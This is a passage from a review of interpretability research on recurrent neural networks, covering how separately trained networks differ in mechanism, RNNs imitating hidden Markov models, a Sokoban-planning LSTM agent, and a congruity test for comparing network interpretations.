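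Both methods work for the intervals in the training data. But if "set" arrives more than 50 steps after "ready", a network that uses one path twice will have reached the end of the path and produced "go" too early. The other kind of network does not necessarily make this mistake.

Turner and colleagues sorted all 400 networks by reducing each one to a small graph that resembles a finite automaton. Each node stands for a region of hidden states that have the same output, are reached by similar inputs and lead to similar futures. The arrows stand for pulses or the passage of time. No single graph described every network, but four covered 93% of them.

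Activity on training intervals predicted a network's graph better than chance, but not reliably. For instance, the two most common types differ only after "go". A researcher who recorded only ordinary trials could easily mistake them for the same mechanism.

In another task, the networks had to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some stored the first pulse with approximate fixed points and others with cycles. Both kinds did well in training, but with stronger pulses or a longer delay, the cycles could make the output oscillate.

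Architecture changed how common each type was. On the interval task, the most common type among GRUs was used by none of the 400 simple RNNs, although simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs shared some types.

### Why the results disagree

Turner and colleagues also examined the task with two noisy signals and, like Maheswaranathan and colleagues, found only differences of degree between networks. The choice of task therefore explains at least part of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much of the output is constrained by training. The tasks with shared solutions require the right output at every step, while their own tasks require an informative output only at the end of a trial.

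Their smallest experiment shows how this could happen. They trained 10,000 two-unit networks to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10. Some networks settled at a fixed point near the target, others circled through it, and others passed it once and then decayed to zero. All three behaviors meet the requirement, because it applies only at time 10.

Networks can also differ in the details of their solutions but share a general mechanism. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) examined varied networks trained to remember an angle, and all of them had a surface in their state space along which the state moved slowly. It is therefore accurate to say that every network stored the angle on a slow surface, but a more specific account of the movement on that surface would not fit them all.

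Random starting weights affect some parts of a mechanism more than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks repeatedly on one task with several rhythms. The units that carried the slow theta rhythm were largely independent of the rest in most runs, but the relations between the faster rhythms varied from run to run. Analyzing only one network could not have shown which of these features was consistent and which varied.

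*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that, on many neuroscience tasks, ordinary training favours simple solutions so strongly that different networks end up with effectively the same one. When the researchers pushed networks away from that solution, they found alternatives that did not use fixed-point attractors and sometimes performed better on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement between separately trained networks is therefore evidence of which solutions training tends to produce, but it does not show that a task can be solved in only one way.

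The solution that training finds depends on what it penalises. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analysed a simple model of remembering a stimulus. Penalising large weights produced a rank-one recurrent matrix, with the input, memory and output along one direction. Penalising large activity produced a high-rank matrix that briefly amplified the stimulus and spread it over many directions. Standard training resembles the first case, so a low-rank explanation that fits a network trained that way might fail for one that learned the same task under a penalty on activity.

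*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measures this variety separately in behaviour, dynamics and weights, using 3,400 RNNs trained on four tasks. Separate measures are useful because networks can agree at one level and differ at another. For example, reordering the hidden units of any RNN rearranges its weight matrices without changing its dynamics.

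### Random switching without a fixed point for each state

Networks with richer behaviour are a harder test of mechanisms known from toy tasks. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models with two to five states. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The RNNs had 50 to 200 ReLU units, received only random noise as input, and were trained by comparing their output sequences with those of the hidden Markov models.

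Torre and colleagues found that every network they analysed had a single fixed point, where its activity settled and stayed if there was no noise. They did not find the mechanism that the three-bit memory most obviously suggests, in which each state has its own stable fixed point and noise occasionally moves the network from one to another.

With noise, the hidden state instead moved around a closed orbit. It moved slowly through some regions, each with its own most likely output, and quickly between them. Linear analysis at the fixed point explained little of this behavior.

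For the network that imitated a two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the switching to individual units. Two groups of three "kick neurons" start the switches, one group for each direction. While the state lingers in one slow region, their input is well below zero, so the ReLU keeps them off. Larger groups of units accumulate the noise and gradually bring the kick neurons close to their threshold. A little more noise then turns them on, and they push the state towards the other slow region.

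Interventions supported this account. Silencing the kick neurons, or the noise that reached them through the larger groups, trapped the network in one region. Doubling either made the state overshoot the other region. Silencing or doubling the noise that drove other units left the switching intact.

This network therefore uses an altered version of the mechanism from the three-bit memory. It still has distinct regions with a threshold between them, but the regions aren't stable fixed points, and noise drives the network instead of just disturbing it.

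The slow regions don't always correspond to the model's states, either. In one family of models, the states formed a chain whose output probabilities changed in even steps from one extreme to the other. Adding states to the chain did not add slow regions to the RNN's orbit, because the network represented the intermediate states through graded changes in its output. Clustering the RNN's hidden states would therefore be a poor way to recover the original model. For models with three fully connected states or four states in a ring, the networks combined several orbits of the same kind.

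The imitation may also be less exact than it seems. The two-state model switches with a probability of 5% at each step, so the time between switches is often very short and sometimes very long. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which would make these times more regular. Three of their four measures (the frequency of each output, of each pair of successive outputs, and of changes) would hardly reflect this difference, but the fourth could, because it compares whole sequences.

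### An agent that plans

The most detailed account of a recurrent network with complex behaviour is of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's hidden state contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives the network time to improve the plan.

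Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds this plan. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one value per square of the board. Each layer updates a square from its three-by-three neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

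Of the 96 channels, 59 store planned paths. For example, a high value on a square in one of the "box right" channels means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Researchers can read the plan directly from individual channels, without training a decoder.

The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some weights switch on path channels next to boxes and targets, and others extend each path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which the weights that extend a path also carry back along it, erasing the path if it reaches a dead end.

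If two directions compete on the same square, each inhibits the other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good paths. After they removed the inhibitory weights between the two directions, both plans stayed active.

They also tested the channels' labels:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory of all 59 path channels | Solve rate drops by 57.6% |
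| Erase the memory of 37 random path channels | Solve rate drops by 41.3% |
| Erase the memory of the 37 other channels | Solve rate drops by 10.5% |
| Rewrite the channels for box moves | Next move changes as intended in 86.3% of cases |
| Rewrite the channels for the agent's own moves | Next move changes as intended in 53.2% of cases |

The last score is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was.

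Better evidence comes from boards larger than the 10 by 10 squares the agent trained on. If the account is right, long paths should need stronger extension weights to stay active. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. This is only one level, but they used the account to choose which weights to change.

Some of the network's parts resemble those of smaller networks. The competition between directions works much like a latch, since it amplifies a small initial difference until one direction wins. The network also stores different plans in separate places, as large GRUs do with symbols. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed. But the main algorithm spreads paths across the board, and toy networks such as counters and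 bit memories do nothing similar, so studying them could not have revealed it.

The network is unusually easy to interpret because it applies the same weights at every square, so an explanation of a few small sets of weights covers the whole board. Symmetries similarly let ARC check several regions of an AlgZoo network at once. An ordinary LSTM lacks this repetition. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not label 21 channels, and their account doesn't predict how often the agent will fail.

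They report that four other separately trained networks had the same kinds of path channels, extension weights and competition. This shows that the mechanism isn't specific to one training run, although all five networks shared an architecture and a task.

### Recurrent language models

Some mechanisms from toy models also appear in LSTMs trained on text. For example, Shibata and colleagues found depth counters in LSTMs with bracketed input, and networks that classify reviews keep a running total.

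Mamba and RWKV differ in that their state updates are linear. This does not rule out the magnitude code, because the toy version of that code also updates its memory by adding scaled vectors. Only choosing the scale and picking the strongest symbol in the output layer require more than a linear memory.

Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about structured state-space models such as Mamba. They suspect that these models could use magnitude codes too, but they did not test any. Their results for large GRUs suggest that a model with enough dimensions would avoid the code. However, they point out that large language models have to represent an enormous number of features in comparatively few dimensions, so even a large model may have too few. Applying the same three interventions to the hidden state of a Mamba or RWKV model would be a good way to test whether it uses magnitude codes.

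### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

All these comparisons required interpreting at least one network first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require this step. They tried it only on transformers, but its definitions don't depend on the architecture.

The test starts with two networks, A and B. Researchers identify the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task and change them to make variants, which should still run the same algorithm as the original. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activity into another's, in both directions.

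Each round asks two questions. Is A at least as close to its own variant as to B? Is B at least as close to its own variant as to A? Every yes scores one point. After n rounds with a total of s points, the result is

congruity = 1 - |s/n - 1|

If A and B run the same algorithm, B should be about as close to A as A's own variants are. Each answer is then about equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the congruity are both close to 1. If both networks are always closer to their own variants, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

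Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between networks whose algorithms were known. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected degrees of similarity.

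They then tested language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that models in the same family solve this task in the same way, but that the two families solve it differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a much larger one.

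The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Models in the same family share an architecture and much of their training, so their activity could be similar for reasons unrelated to how they solve this task. To separate the two explanations, we would need models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one. The experiment also relied on earlier work to identify which parts of each model mattered.

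Sun and Toneva support the method with two bounds. One of them is

difference between interpretations ≥ (d - e) / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two networks' internal activities, e allows for imperfect measurements and for differences between the networks' outputs, and L measures how strongly a small change in a network's components can change its activity. A large enough distance therefore implies different interpretations. The other bound works in the opposite direction, but it becomes looser as a wider range of networks fits the same interpretation. For a vague interpretation such as "the network counts", similar activity guarantees very little.

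Recurrent networks would be a hard test for a measure based on linear maps. The RNNs that stored three bits had nearly the same fixed points but different geometry, so the measure might place them far apart, which would wrongly suggest that they use different algorithms.

The small and large GRUs that repeat sequences pose the opposite problem. The small networks use the magnitude code, in which the state is a weighted sum of the symbols' vectors. A linear map can produce this sum from the state of a large network, which stores each position separately, so a test in that direction alone would find a close match. In the other direction, a linear decoder recovered only 1% of the sequences from networks with 64 units, compared with 99% from those with 1,024. Sun and Toneva's measure uses both directions, so it should detect the difference.

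The result of any such test holds only for the kinds of input tried. For instance, a researcher would have to include what happens after "go" to tell apart the two most common types among Turner and colleagues' networks.
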